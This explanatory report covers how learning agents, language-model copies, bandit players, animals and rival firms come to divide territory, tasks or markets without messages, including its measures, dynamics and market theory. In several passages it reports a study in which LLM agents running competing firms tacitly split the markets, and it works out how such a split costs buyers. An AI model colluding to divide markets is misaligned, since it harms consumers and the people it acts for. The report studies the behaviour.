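# How Independently Trained Agents Divide Territory, Tasks and Markets Without Communicating

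## What a spontaneous division is and how it is measured

When several learning agents share a world or a market, they often end up splitting it, each keeping to its own region, job or product. The simplest case has two foraging agents and two patches that each yield ten units of food a day. An agent alone on a patch eats all ten. Two agents on the same patch get five each, and the food on the other patch goes to waste. At first both agents wander between the patches. After enough days, one goes to the left patch nearly every day, the other goes to the right patch, and neither changes its habit.

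A stable pattern of this kind, in which each agent keeps mostly to its own part of the space, tasks, products or customers, is called a *partition*, or *division*. Turn-taking is also a form of coordination, but it isn't a partition. Two foragers that swapped patches every morning would never collide or waste food, but neither would have a patch of its own.

A division is *spontaneous* if nobody built it in. The agents have no assigned roles, exchange no messages, and earn no reward for being different. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents without assigned roles in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. Three ended up eating about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and ate none, and the seventh hardly moved. By contrast, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*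 (2026) includes a programmed division in Overcooked, a video game in which two agents cook and deliver soups. A scripted cook works mainly in its own half of the kitchen, or handles only ingredients while its partner handles serving.

The two foragers meet the condition about rewards even though they earn more when apart, because they are rewarded for food and not for separating. Some researchers add a bonus for behaving unlike one's teammates, which makes a split unsurprising. The XOR game, which Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) use as a test in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, is a borderline case. Two players each pick one of two actions, and both get 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. The game reduces the foraging problem to the collision alone.

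### Rewards, equilibria and conventions

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Its *policy* at any moment is the rule that determines how likely it is to take each action in each situation. Rewards are *individual* if each agent's reward depends only on its own results, and *shared* if all agents receive the same reward for what the group achieves.

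Whether a division appears can depend on whether the agents receive individual or shared rewards. Suppose two foragers can each choose between a left patch that yields ten units and a right patch that yields four. With individual rewards, both choose the left patch, because each gets five units by sharing it and would get four by having the right patch to itself. With a shared reward, they split up, because the pair then collects fourteen units instead of ten.

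A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. With two equal patches, both ways of splitting are equilibria, because a forager that leaves its patch to join the other drops from ten units to five. Both going left is not an equilibrium, since either could move and double its food. In a third equilibrium, each forager flips a fair coin every morning. Each averages 7.5 units and cannot do better by changing, because the other's coin flip makes left and right equally good on average. This is worse for both than splitting up, but it is the natural baseline for agents that have no way to break the tie.

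Games like this one, where each agent does best by choosing something different from the others, are *anti-coordination games*. Which agent gets which patch is a *convention*, one of several workable patterns, and it lasts because everyone expects the others to follow it. Nothing about the left patch makes it better suited to the first agent. How learners leave the coin-flipping state and settle into one of the splits depends on the learning dynamics, and in some settings there is a proof that they do.

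### Three meanings of "independently trained"

Papers use "independent" for quite different set-ups, and evidence from one does not carry over to another without argument.

*Learners trained side by side* learn at the same time in one environment, with separate policies and separate rewards or updates. In *Individual Specialization in Multi-Task Environments with Multiagent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) gave each agent its own network and rewarded it for the tasks it completed itself. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) also trained two separate agents, as cooks in Overcooked, but rewarded both for every soup. Each cook also got small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and these shrank to zero over the first quarter of training. In both designs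 the agents train together throughout, so a split between them can be the result of a long mutual adjustment that neither could repeat with a new partner.

*Agents trained apart* do not interact until training is over. Researchers test them by comparing *self-play*, where an agent works with its training partners or copies of itself, with *cross-play*, where agents from separate training runs work together. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with ten agents in a kitchen layout called Counter Circuit. The average score was 163 in self-play and 59 in cross-play.

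Clashing conventions explain only part of the gap. When the researchers started training episodes from a wider range of situations, still without letting the ten agents train together, cross-play rose to 140. Much of the trouble had come from agents landing in situations they had never seen. Agents can also get better at working with strangers. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on the harder OvercookedV2 kitchens, from language models that write their policies as computer programs. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains that agents in these tests normally agree on the training algorithm beforehand but have no other contact, so even agents trained "apart" have something in common.

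*Copies of one model* are several agents run from the same trained model, each with its own instructions, memory and observations. Their symmetry can keep them from dividing a task. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots midway between two single-robot charging bays. If the robots are identical and see the same thing, they always pick the same bay. In the XOR game, two copies with a deterministic policy (one that always gives the same action in the same situation) earn nothing, however long they train. Choosing at random gives them a success rate of 0.5. Patil and colleagues reach 1.0 by letting each agent draw a random number, show it to the others and act according to the number's rank. But showing a number is a form of communication, and the agents draw new numbers at every step, so none keeps a lasting role.

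In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model play single-round games with no messages or history, and told each copy that its counterpart was the same model. On their scale, −1 is the worst joint result, 0 is the Nash baseline and +1 is the best joint result. Several small models scored below −0.5 in anti-coordination games because both copies repeatedly chose the same option. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better, with GPT-5.6 Luna scoring 0.86 or higher.

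Two copies reading exactly the same prompt put the same odds on each of two options, so they choose differently at most half the time. The copies in the test did so more often, so their prompts must have differed. The most likely difference is that the test queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, although the paper's discussion treats the copies as having no such index to break the tie. Differences in surroundings can also break the tie. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), each agent on a lattice answers the same query about its own state and its neighbours' states, and mixed traffic can still sort itself into one-way lanes.

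### What agents can learn without messages

In this literature, agents "without communication" usually lack a message channel but can still get information from one another. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term *implicit communication* for signals that agents send through their actions or leave in the environment, and compares these signals to the scent trails ants lay. Gessler and colleagues observed that agents that had trained together placed an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal to their partner.

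Markets give agents much more information about each other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had pairs of copies of one language model run competing firms with no way to talk. Each firm saw past prices and its own sales and market share for up to fifteen rounds. A firm that sold 20 units and held 25% of the market can work out that its rival sold 60. The rival's behaviour was therefore nearly public, so a division in this setting is weaker evidence of coordination without information than "no communication" suggests.

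### Measuring a division, and what chance produces

Some apparent division turns up by luck. Let $n$ foragers each choose one of $n$ patches at random. A given forager misses a given patch with probability $1-1/n$, so the chance that everyone misses it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n,$$

which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as $n$ grows. For ten foragers it is 35%. Random wanderers thus cover around six and a half patches out of ten, and an observer who finds 65% of the patches occupied has found nothing yet. A perfect split is much better evidence, at least in large groups: two random foragers achieve one half the time, ten of them fewer than four times in 10,000.

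The same caution applies to an early study of web-crawling programs. *Centralized reward system gives rise to fast and efficient work sharing* measured territory by the share of visited sites that only one crawler had visited, which was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Two crawlers that each visited a random half of all sites would score 0.67, so the share is hard to interpret as a sign of separation without knowing how much of the web each crawler covered.

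**Jensen-Shannon divergence** (JSD) compares how agents distribute their actions. For two agents with action distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$, take the average $M=\tfrac12(P_1+P_2)$ and compute

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_a P_1(a)\log_2\frac{P_1(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a P_2(a)\log_2\frac{P_2(a)}{M(a)}.$$

The JSD is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If one forager goes left on 90% of days and the other goes right on 90% of days, $M$ gives each direction a probability of 0.5, and each sum comes to $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2\approx 0.53$, so the JSD is also 0.53. Mieczkowski and colleagues classify pairs at 0.5 or above as specialists (agents that each do a narrow share of the tasks) and pairs below 0.5 as generalists (agents that do all of the tasks), so these foragers are just above the threshold for specialists.

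Recording too few actions inflates the measure. Two agents that follow the same policy, with seven equally likely actions, would score a little over 0.1 on average if someone recorded only twenty actions from each. The choice of categories matters at least as much. The kitchen study counts kinds of action, such as picking up onions or serving soup, and ignores where they happen. According to the study, Counter Circuit encourages generalists, who may occupy separate regions of the kitchen. A pair that divides the floor this way still scores near zero.

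**The two-task index** scores a single agent. If it has done the first task $t_1$ times and the second $t_2$ times, its specialization is

$$S=\frac{|t_1-t_2|}{t_1+t_2}.$$

An agent that does 30 of one task and 10 of the other scores $20/40=0.5$. An agent that flips a fair coin before each task should count as having no specialization, but its score averages 0.25 over ten tasks and about 0.025 over a thousand. This could mislead a study of group size, because when more agents compete for the same work, they may each complete fewer tasks, which raises the index even if specialization hasn't changed. Gasparrini and colleagues, who found more specialization among six agents than among two, counted tasks over 1,000 episodes, which should keep this noise small. A more basic problem is that the index doesn't compare agents with each other. If six agents all do only the first task, each scores a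 perfect 1 even though they haven't divided the work.

**The Herfindahl-Hirschman index** (HHI) comes from competition policy. It is the sum of the squared market shares $s_i$ of all firms in a market:

$$\mathrm{HHI}=\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Officials write shares as percentages. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 2,600 out of a maximum of 10,000. Simulation papers mostly use fractions, so the same market scores 0.26. The department generally considers a market above 1,800 (0.18) highly concentrated. Every market with two firms exceeds that threshold, so it can't distinguish between outcomes in a two-firm experiment. Two firms with equal shares score 0.5, the lowest possible value, and two with 80% and 20% score $0.64+0.04=0.68$.

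The HHI can exceed 0.5 without collusion, so even 0.5 can be the wrong baseline. In the main experiment by Lin and colleagues, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. Suppose each firm chose the output that maximized its profit for one round, given the other's output. Under the experiment's demand curve, the lower-cost producer of each product would sell about 47 units and the higher-cost producer about 27, giving an HHI of 0.54. The researchers tested their results against a benchmark of this kind, and in one representative run the HHI reached 1.0 for both products.

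The index also has to be calculated separately for each product. Two firms that each sell one product can have equal shares of total sales, so pooling the products would bring the HHI back to 0.5 and hide the split. An HHI of 1.0 in both products could also mean that one firm had driven the other out of both, so it is still necessary to check which firm sells which product.

These measures show the pattern of a division, but not why it holds or who gains from it. Two firms may sell one product each because each makes its own more cheaply, or because each expects a costly fight if it enters the other's market. The HHI is 1.0 in both cases. Determining whether buyers lose requires a separate calculation of consumer surplus, which is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. Similarly, a JSD of 1 for the foragers could reflect two equal patches and two well-fed agents, or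 one nearly bare patch whose agent has learned to stay away from a stronger neighbour.

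## Theory: why learners that never talk end up apart

Two foragers that each flip a coin every morning to choose between patches A and B are at a Nash equilibrium, but learners tend to leave it. To see why, suppose that each agent gets a payoff of 1 if they choose different patches and 0 if they choose the same one, as in the XOR game. The first agent picks A with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$.

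For the first agent, A pays when the other agent is on B, so A is worth $1-q$ on average and B is worth $q$. The difference is $1-2q$. A learner raises $p$ when this is positive and lowers it when it is negative. It learns slowly if it almost always makes the same choice, because it then has little to compare. A standard model that captures both effects is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(1-2q),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)(1-2p).$$

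Biologists use equations of the same form, the *replicator dynamics*, for the shares of different behaviours in an evolving population.

At $p=q=\tfrac12$ both rates are zero, so the even mix is a resting point. To find out what happens nearby, write $p=\tfrac12+x$ and $q=\tfrac12+y$, with $x$ and $y$ small. Then $p(1-p)$ is about $\tfrac14$ and $1-2q=-2y$, so $x$ changes at a rate of about $-y/2$, and $y$ at about $-x/2$. Subtracting and adding the two gives

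$$\frac{d(x-y)}{dt}=\tfrac12(x-y),\qquad \frac{d(x+y)}{dt}=-\tfrac12(x+y).$$

When both agents lean towards the same patch, they crowd each other and both back off, so the shared leaning dies out. But if one leans towards A and the other towards B, each leaves the other's favourite patch free more often. This strengthens both leanings, and the difference between the agents grows exponentially. Mathematicians call a resting point like this a *saddle*, meaning that it is stable in one direction and unstable in another.

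Suppose the agents start at $p=0.51$ and $q=0.49$. Then $p$ reaches 0.6 after about 4.6 units of time, 0.9 after 8.4 and 0.99 after 11, while $q$ falls by the same amounts. Each agent's average payoff is 0.5 at the start, 0.52 when $p$ is 0.6, 0.82 when $p$ is 0.9, and 1 once they are fully apart. More than half of the time needed for $p$ to reach 0.9 therefore passes while the payoff barely changes. Making the initial difference ten times smaller delays the split by only another 4.6 units, so a very small chance difference is enough to separate the agents and determine which patch each one gets. Learners that act at random produce such differences all the time.

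The division lasts without enforcement because an agent that enters the other's territory loses its payoff in that same round. Some divisions between rival firms, by contrast, last only because each firm expects to be punished later if it enters the other's market.

### Market entry games

Economists study the same problem with more agents as the *market entry game*. Each of $N$ agents enters a market or stays out. An agent that stays out receives a fixed payoff $v$. An agent that enters receives $v+r(c-m)$, where $m$ is the number of entrants, $c$ is the market's capacity and $r$ is the amount by which each extra entrant lowers the payoff from entering. With two agents, $r=2$ and $c=1.5$, the learning equations are the same as those of the two-patch game, with "enter" in place of "patch A".

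Reasoning about what others will do does little to help agents split up. Kets (2007) points out in *The minority game* that if all commuters expect the others to take road A, nobody takes it and the expectation is wrong. There are also many ways to split up. In the minority game, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. With eleven players, the game has 924 equilibria in which everyone makes a fixed choice, and none is the obvious one to choose.

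Agents can learn to divide a market without any of them calculating how. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, proved that under two well-known learning rules, play converges to a *pure* equilibrium, in which each agent always makes the same choice. Some agents always enter the market and the rest always stay out, which Duffy and Hopkins call *sorting*.

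Their example has six agents, with $v=8$, $r=2$ and $c=2.1$. In a pure equilibrium exactly two enter, and there are 15 possible pairs. The two entrants earn 8.20 each and the other four earn 8.00. In the equilibrium where all six randomize in the same way, each enters with probability 0.22 and earns 8.00. So sorting gives two agents an extra 0.20 and the other four nothing, whereas in the two-patch game it doubled everyone's payoff. Learners leave the mix because it is unstable, and they would do so even if the group gained almost nothing. (Duffy and Hopkins chose these numbers for a laboratory experiment with people.)

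The proof has four steps.

1. Replace the random learning process by its average motion, which gives equations very close to the replicator dynamics.
2. Find a quantity that rises whenever the system moves. The system then cannot go round in circles, so it has to settle at a resting point.
3. Show that every equilibrium in which several agents randomize is a saddle.
4. Show that the randomness in the agents' choices knocks the process off any saddle, with probability one.

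That leaves only the pure equilibria. The theorem applies only when the capacity isn't a whole number. Otherwise one agent can be exactly indifferent between entering and staying out, and the number of equilibria becomes infinite. The theorem also assumes that the same agents play an unchanging game and give every past round equal weight, so that their adjustments get smaller over time. The result holds in the limit and doesn't give the number of rounds the agents need.

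The two learning rules differ in how much an agent has to know. Under *basic reinforcement*, an agent keeps a total for each action, adds each payoff to the total of the action that earned it, and chooses actions with probability proportional to their totals. If both totals stand at 10 and the agent enters alone in the six-agent game, earning 10.20, its probability of entering rises from 50% to 67%. The agent needs no information about the others and may not know that they exist. The rule makes sense only if payoffs are positive. Agents that use it reach an exact pure equilibrium with probability one.

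Under *hypothetical reinforcement*, an agent also credits the action it did not take with the payoff that action would have earned. This requires knowing the payoff rule and how many others entered. The agent then chooses by an exponential formula, in which a higher value of the parameter $\beta$ makes it favor the action with the better record more strongly. If $\beta$ is large enough, the agents settle near a pure equilibrium, but not exactly at it, because the formula never rules an action out completely. With $\beta=5$, the six-agent market has 1.78 entrants on average, compared with 2 at the pure equilibrium. In the equations, learning is also much faster than under basic reinforcement.

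Under the second rule, all agents observe the same number of entrants, but an agent that stayed out counts itself as one more when it evaluates entering. It therefore credits entering with $r$ less than an entrant does. Each time one agent enters and another stays out, the entrant's total for entering rises by $r$ relative to the other's. If one agent enters more often than another, the gap between their totals keeps growing.

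Kets describes a model of the minority game, popular among physicists, in which players ignore how their own choices would have affected which side won. Each player has a few random rules for choosing a side based on recent results, and scores each rule by whether it would have picked the winning side. The players still form groups whose rules lead them to opposite sides, so the crowd spreads out. But the same rule can pick a different side as recent results change, so players need not settle on one side.

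### Why the crowd settles before its members do

The number of agents that enter settles long before the agents sort into those that enter and those that stay out. Near the symmetric mix, the equations for $N$ agents behave much like those for two, but an error in the expected number of entrants shrinks $N-1$ times as fast as differences between agents grow. The two rates are equal with two agents, and with six the error shrinks five times as fast as the differences grow. Overcrowding pushes every agent in the same direction, so their corrections add up, while the difference between two agents grows only through the effect of one agent's own presence.

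Perepelitsa (2015), in *The time scales of the aggregate learning and sorting*, estimated both times for large groups. If $M$ is the number of rounds per unit of time and $h$ is the typical size of a payoff change, they are of the order

$$\tau_{\text{aggregate}}=\frac{1}{MNh},\qquad \tau_{\text{sorting}}=\frac{1}{MNh^2}.$$

For 100 agents and $h=0.001$, the average number of entrants approaches capacity after roughly 10 rounds, and sorting becomes noticeable after roughly 10,000. Perepelitsa tracks the distribution of agents' *propensities*, their accumulated tendencies to enter. While the market is too full or too empty, the whole distribution drifts in one direction. Once the number of entrants is about right, the drift stops, and chance slowly spreads the propensities until nearly all agents have a very high or a very low one.

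The sorting estimate is probably too long, though. Perepelitsa's equation leaves out one agent's effect, which is tiny in a large crowd, but that effect separated the agents in the two-patch game. By a rough calculation, it would sort them on its own in about $1/h$ rounds, or 1,000 in the example. This is shorter than the estimate whenever $Nh$ is below 1, and the derivation assumes that $Nh$ is small. The order of events doesn't change, since 1,000 rounds is still a hundred times as long as 10.

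Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026) make the approach more rigorous in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*. For agents that learn by basic reinforcement, they derive a partial differential equation for the distribution of propensities and prove that it has exactly one solution. In that solution, all the agents leave any fixed middle range of propensities in the long run, which is sorting. They also prove that the average share of entrants ends up close to the equilibrium level if, in addition, drift dominates random spreading and every agent keeps at least a small probability of entering.

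These theorems are about the equation, which Bou Dagher and colleagues derive from the learning agents by assuming that different agents' propensities are statistically independent. They call this assumption plausible for large groups but do not prove it. It also removes each agent's small effect on its own surroundings, so the doubt about sorting times applies to the new model too.

If a simulation stops after the number of agents in each place has settled but before individual agents have sorted themselves between places, it will show the right numbers but no division. That result would not contradict the theory.

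### Splitting up by collision: multi-player bandits

The learners so far were not designed to separate. Computer scientists have also studied how little information agents need when their learning rule is designed to separate them. They use a model called the *multi-player bandit*. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, one player repeatedly picks one of $K$ options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picked. With several players, those that pick the same option in the same round collide and get nothing. The standard application is radio devices searching for free channels. Researchers measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best fixed assignment of players to options.

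Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, introduced a rule called *musical chairs*. It works like this:

1. Every player without a seat picks one of the options at random.
2. If it collides with anyone, it gets nothing and picks again at random in the next round.
3. If it has the option to itself, it sits down and picks that option in every later round, even if others bump into it.

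With two players and two options, the first picks differ half the time, and both players then settle immediately. Otherwise they try again. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still colliding after ten rounds is one in 1,024. Three players with three options need 3.75 rounds on average. The last player is slow to settle because it isn't told which option is free. *Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (2026) uses the same procedure and stresses that players have to discover the free options by trial and error.

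Musical chairs is faster than an older rule that Boursier and Perchet (2022) describe in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, because a settled player stays put after a collision and the newcomer has to move. Under the older rule, a player starts picking at random again after every collision, so a newcomer can displace someone who had already settled.

Before they can divide the good options, players need to know which ones are good and how many players there are. Rosenski and colleagues have them start by picking at random for many rounds. When $N$ players pick at random from $K$ options, each avoids a collision with probability $(1-1/K)^{N-1}$, so a player can work out $N$ from how often it collides. With ten options and collisions in 34% of rounds, there must be five players. They then play musical chairs on the five options each believes are best. With high probability, total regret stays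 below a fixed bound however long the game goes on.

Learning what the options are worth takes up nearly all of the time players need to settle. With ten options, a gap of just over 0.1 between the fifth best and the sixth best, and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the formula gives about 144,000 rounds of random picking. After that, a player needs at most 37 rounds on average to find an option no other player has taken.

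If players come and go, a player who has settled on a mediocre option won't notice that a better one has become free. Rosenski and colleagues deal with this by restarting the whole procedure at intervals, which requires a shared clock.

All of these guarantees assume that every player follows the rule. Learners that ignore each other can do much worse. Boursier and Perchet report in their survey that players who each run UCB, a standard single-player rule that picks the option with the highest plausible average payoff, do well on average but seem to collide indefinitely in some runs. This has been proved for idealized machines with unlimited numerical precision, but the question was still open for real computers at the time of the survey. In the extreme case, because UCB makes no random choices, two players with identical records and the same way of breaking ties are stuck like the deterministic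 copies in the XOR game.

#### Can players coordinate without any signal at all?

Players without a message channel can still communicate by colliding on purpose. Boursier and Perchet describe algorithms in which players agree in advance that at certain times a collision stands for a 1 and no collision for a 0. The players then use this code to send each other their estimates in binary. Such algorithms can match the performance of a central controller.

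*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) studies players that see only their own rewards, so they can't tell a collision from bad luck. Using a modified version of the musical chairs algorithm, they still end up on different good options with high probability.

Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, go further and require that players never collide. They consider two players, Alice and Bob, and three options. The obvious plan, in which Alice takes the best option and Bob the second best, can fail when two options are almost equally good, because Alice and Bob may rank them differently and choose the same one.

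Their solution is a map, agreed in advance, that tells each player what to do for every possible set of estimates. Alice and Bob have slightly different estimates, so they may be on opposite sides of a border on the map. The plan is safe if, at every border, Alice's choice on one side never matches Bob's choice on the other. Suppose Alice takes 3 and Bob takes 1 where options 1 and 3 are best, and Alice takes 2 and Bob takes 1 where 1 and 2 are best. The border between these two regions is safe because only Alice's choice changes. But if Alice takes 3 and Bob takes 2 where 2 and 3 are best, they may both choose 2 near the border with the region where 1 and 2 are best, because Bob may switch to 2 while Alice is still choosing it.

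Bubeck and Budzinski fix this by having Alice and Bob swap roles partway through one region. To avoid colliding during the swap, they cross a narrow strip in which one of them takes the worst option. They position the strip using a random number both can see, so that the true values rarely fall inside it. With probability at least $1-1/T$, the players never collide in $T$ rounds. Their expected regret is at most $2^{20}\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the average loss per round goes to zero as $T$ grows. But because $2^{20}$ is about a million, the bound only becomes informative after roughly eight trillion rounds.

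Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended the result to any number of players, as long as there are at least as many options as players. The shared random number can come from any public source, such as the weather. The regret bound now includes a factor of $K^{11/2}$, which is over 300,000 for ten options.

So agents can divide options without exchanging signals during the game, but they need a shared plan made before it starts. These results show that such a division is possible, but we can infer little from them about agents trained separately, which have no such plan.

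### Territory as a convention

In musical chairs, a player who is already seated keeps the chair, and a newcomer has to leave. Biologists had studied this rule decades earlier in animals, many of which seem to respect ownership. The individual that was there first usually wins, and often no other animal challenges it.

John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed animal fights in 1973 with what became known as the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over a territory. A *hawk* fights for it, while a *dove* gives way to a hawk, and two doves each get it half the time. Suppose the territory is worth 2 and an injury takes 4 from the loser of a fight. Two hawks then average $(2-4)/2=-1$ each.

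| Payoff to the animal in the row | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

The hawk-dove game is an anti-coordination game, since each animal does best by playing the opposite of what the other plays. If the animals cannot tell their roles apart, each plays hawk half the time in equilibrium, and either action earns 0.5 on average.

Now suppose each animal can see which of them was there first, and follows the rule "owner stays, intruder leaves". An animal that is the owner half the time gets 2 in those encounters and 0 in the others, an average of 1. Neither animal gains by breaking the rule. An intruder that fights gets −1 instead of 0, and an owner that plays dove against a retreating intruder gets 1 instead of 2. The rule works even if the animals are equally strong and the territory is worth the same to both.

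The opposite rule, "owner leaves, intruder takes over", also earns 1 on average and is just as stable. Any visible difference between the players could settle the contest. *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell, 2006) gives the example of a rule that the player facing the sun backs down. The theory therefore explains why there is a convention, but not why owners win so consistently in nature. Many biologists concluded that pure convention was the wrong explanation, because owners usually do have some advantage. They may be stronger on average, or know the territory better.

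Kokko and colleagues defend the convention with a more realistic model. In the simple game the prize and the cost of fighting are fixed numbers. In a real population they depend on what everyone does: if fights are frequent, a territory is worth less because its owner will soon have to defend it again. Their model has owners, which breed, and "floaters", which have no territory and either wait for an owner to die or try to take over. It has several possible end points:

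- Floaters respect owners completely when owners die often enough for vacancies to open up and fights are dangerous.
- Everyone fights when floaters die quickly and rarely come across a territory, because they have little to lose.
- In between, owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them.

The paradoxical rule is also stable whenever complete respect for owners is, but it is hard to reach. A population in which everyone fights either stays that way or evolves partial or complete respect for owners. The convention a population ends up with therefore depends on its history, much as which forager gets patch A depends on luck.

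#### Territories that animals learn

The hawk-dove game assumes that a territory already exists and predicts who gets it. Learning models are meant to explain where the boundaries come from. *Bridging the gap between mechanistic and adaptive explanations of territory formation* (Morrell and Kokko, 2005) describes a model by Judy Stamps and V. V. Krishnan, based on young *Anolis aeneus* lizards settling in a new habitat. In the model, an area becomes more attractive to an animal as the animal gets to know it, and less attractive after a fight there. The animal returns only if the good experiences outweigh the bad. Repeated fights are therefore enough to keep other animals away, even if nobody wins them.

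That model shows that avoidance can produce exclusive territories, but not that avoiding fights benefits the animals. Researchers use game-theoretic models to study which behaviors are beneficial, usually in a simpler world. Morrell and Kokko cite Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Eldridge Adams among those who studied how two animals divide a line between them.

Morrell and Kokko combined the two approaches in a simulation of many animals on a grid. Each animal keeps a score between 0 and 1 for every square, gradually expands into neighbouring squares, and fights wherever its range overlaps with another's. All animals are equally strong, and chance decides the fights. "Cautious" animals lower a square's score after any fight, even one they won. "Common-sense" animals lower it after a loss or a draw, and "daring" animals only after a loss. "Paradoxical" animals do the reverse of common-sense ones.

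When fights were very harmful and there were few animals, cautious animals did best. They ended up with well-defined exclusive territories, and more aggressive types could not invade. When fights did little harm and the area was crowded, territories broke down into large overlapping ranges. The simulation also suggests another reason why paradoxical behaviour is rare. If many fights end in a draw, animals that return after a draw keep fighting.

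Some other models of animal territory fit this report's question less well. Morrell and Kokko mention models of wolves that rely on scent marks, which are signals. *How do animal territories form and change?* describes a model of fire ants in which neighbouring colonies push against a shared border, but the territories exist from the start.

### When theory predicts no split

Learning drives agents apart only when they earn more by being apart. In the two-patch game, if agents earn $a$ on different patches and $b$ on the same patch, the learning rate is multiplied by $a-b$. When $a=b$, nothing drives them apart, and when $b$ is larger, they end up on the same patch. Agents with individual rewards also crowd together when one patch is more than twice as good as the other, as the foragers with the ten-unit and four-unit patches did.

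Agents can look divided even if they don't affect each other. Suppose both patches always give the same reward and each agent learns by basic reinforcement. An agent becomes more likely to repeat its early choices, so it settles into a habit by chance. If its reward total for each patch starts at the size of one reward, its final probability of choosing A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the probabilities of two such agents differ by a third on average. Training each agent alone would show how much of an apparent split comes from this.

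**The agents keep exploring too much.** With the exponential choice formula, a small difference between the agents in the two-patch game grows only if $\beta$ is greater than 2. At $\beta=2$, an agent that has always received 1 from A and 0 from B would still pick B about 12% of the time. With that much exploration or more, the even mix is stable and the agents never separate. At $\beta=3$ they do separate, and each spends about 93% of its time on its own patch. Exploration that fades during training can therefore delay a split without preventing it.

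**The agents are forced to have the same policy.** If a single set of parameters controls both agents, then $p=q$ at all times, and the equation becomes $dp/dt=p(1-p)(1-2p)$. The value of $p$ then converges to $\tfrac12$ from any starting point between 0 and 1. Because the agents can never differ, no difference can grow, and they are stuck at an average payoff of 0.5. The same thing happens in the hawk-dove game when animals can't tell owner from intruder.

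Agents that share a policy can still split up if the policy responds to something that differs between them, such as who arrived first. The difference can also come from what each agent remembers. Two copies of the musical-chairs program are identical, but each picks at random independently and remembers whether it has found a seat, so with two options they take two rounds on average to separate.

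## Theory: when rival firms divide markets without an agreement

Firms that keep out of each other's markets need a different explanation from foragers that keep to their own patches, because a firm that enters a rival's market usually profits until the rival responds.

### Competition in quantities

Economists often study such firms with a model called *Cournot competition*. Each firm decides how much to produce without seeing its rivals' decisions for that round. The firms sell identical goods, and their total output sets the price. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that found roughly this kind of competition in crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity.

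Consider two firms and two products, with the numbers that Lin and colleagues used in their experiment with language models. If the firms together make $Q$ units of a product, it sells for

$$P=100-\frac{Q}{2}.$$

Firm 1 makes product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50. Firm 2 has the opposite costs.

If firm 1 makes $x$ units of product A and firm 2 makes $y$, firm 1 earns $(100-\tfrac{x+y}{2}-40)\,x$, which is largest when $x=60-y/2$. Firm 2 has a unit cost of 50, so its best output is $y=50-x/2$. Both equations hold only when firm 1 makes 46.7 units and firm 2 makes 26.7. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and the price is 63.3.

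The most eager buyer would have paid nearly 100, and the last one pays exactly what the product is worth to them. Consumer surplus is therefore the area of a triangle, $\tfrac12\times 36.7\times 73.3\approx 1{,}344$. Firm 1 earns 1,089 on the product and firm 2 earns 356. Adding these profits to consumer surplus gives a *total surplus* of 2,789.

If firm 2 stays out of product A and firm 1 stays out of B, firm 1 makes 60 units of A, sells them for 70 each and earns 1,800. Compared with competition, buyers lose 444 and the firms gain 356, a net loss of 89.

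| Per product and round | Competition in quantities | Full division | Competition in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at a cost of 40 | 46.7 | 60 | 100 |
| Output at a cost of 50 | 26.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 | 50 |
| Consumer surplus | 1,344 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Profit of both firms | 1,444 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Total surplus | 2,789 | 2,700 | 3,500 |

The last column is for firms that set prices instead of quantities. Because the goods are identical, every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Firm 1 can take all of product A by charging just under 50, the lowest price at which firm 2 breaks even. Each firm then sells only one product, as it would under collusion, but because the firms are competing, buyers pay 50 instead of 70.

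### Firms that only react to each other

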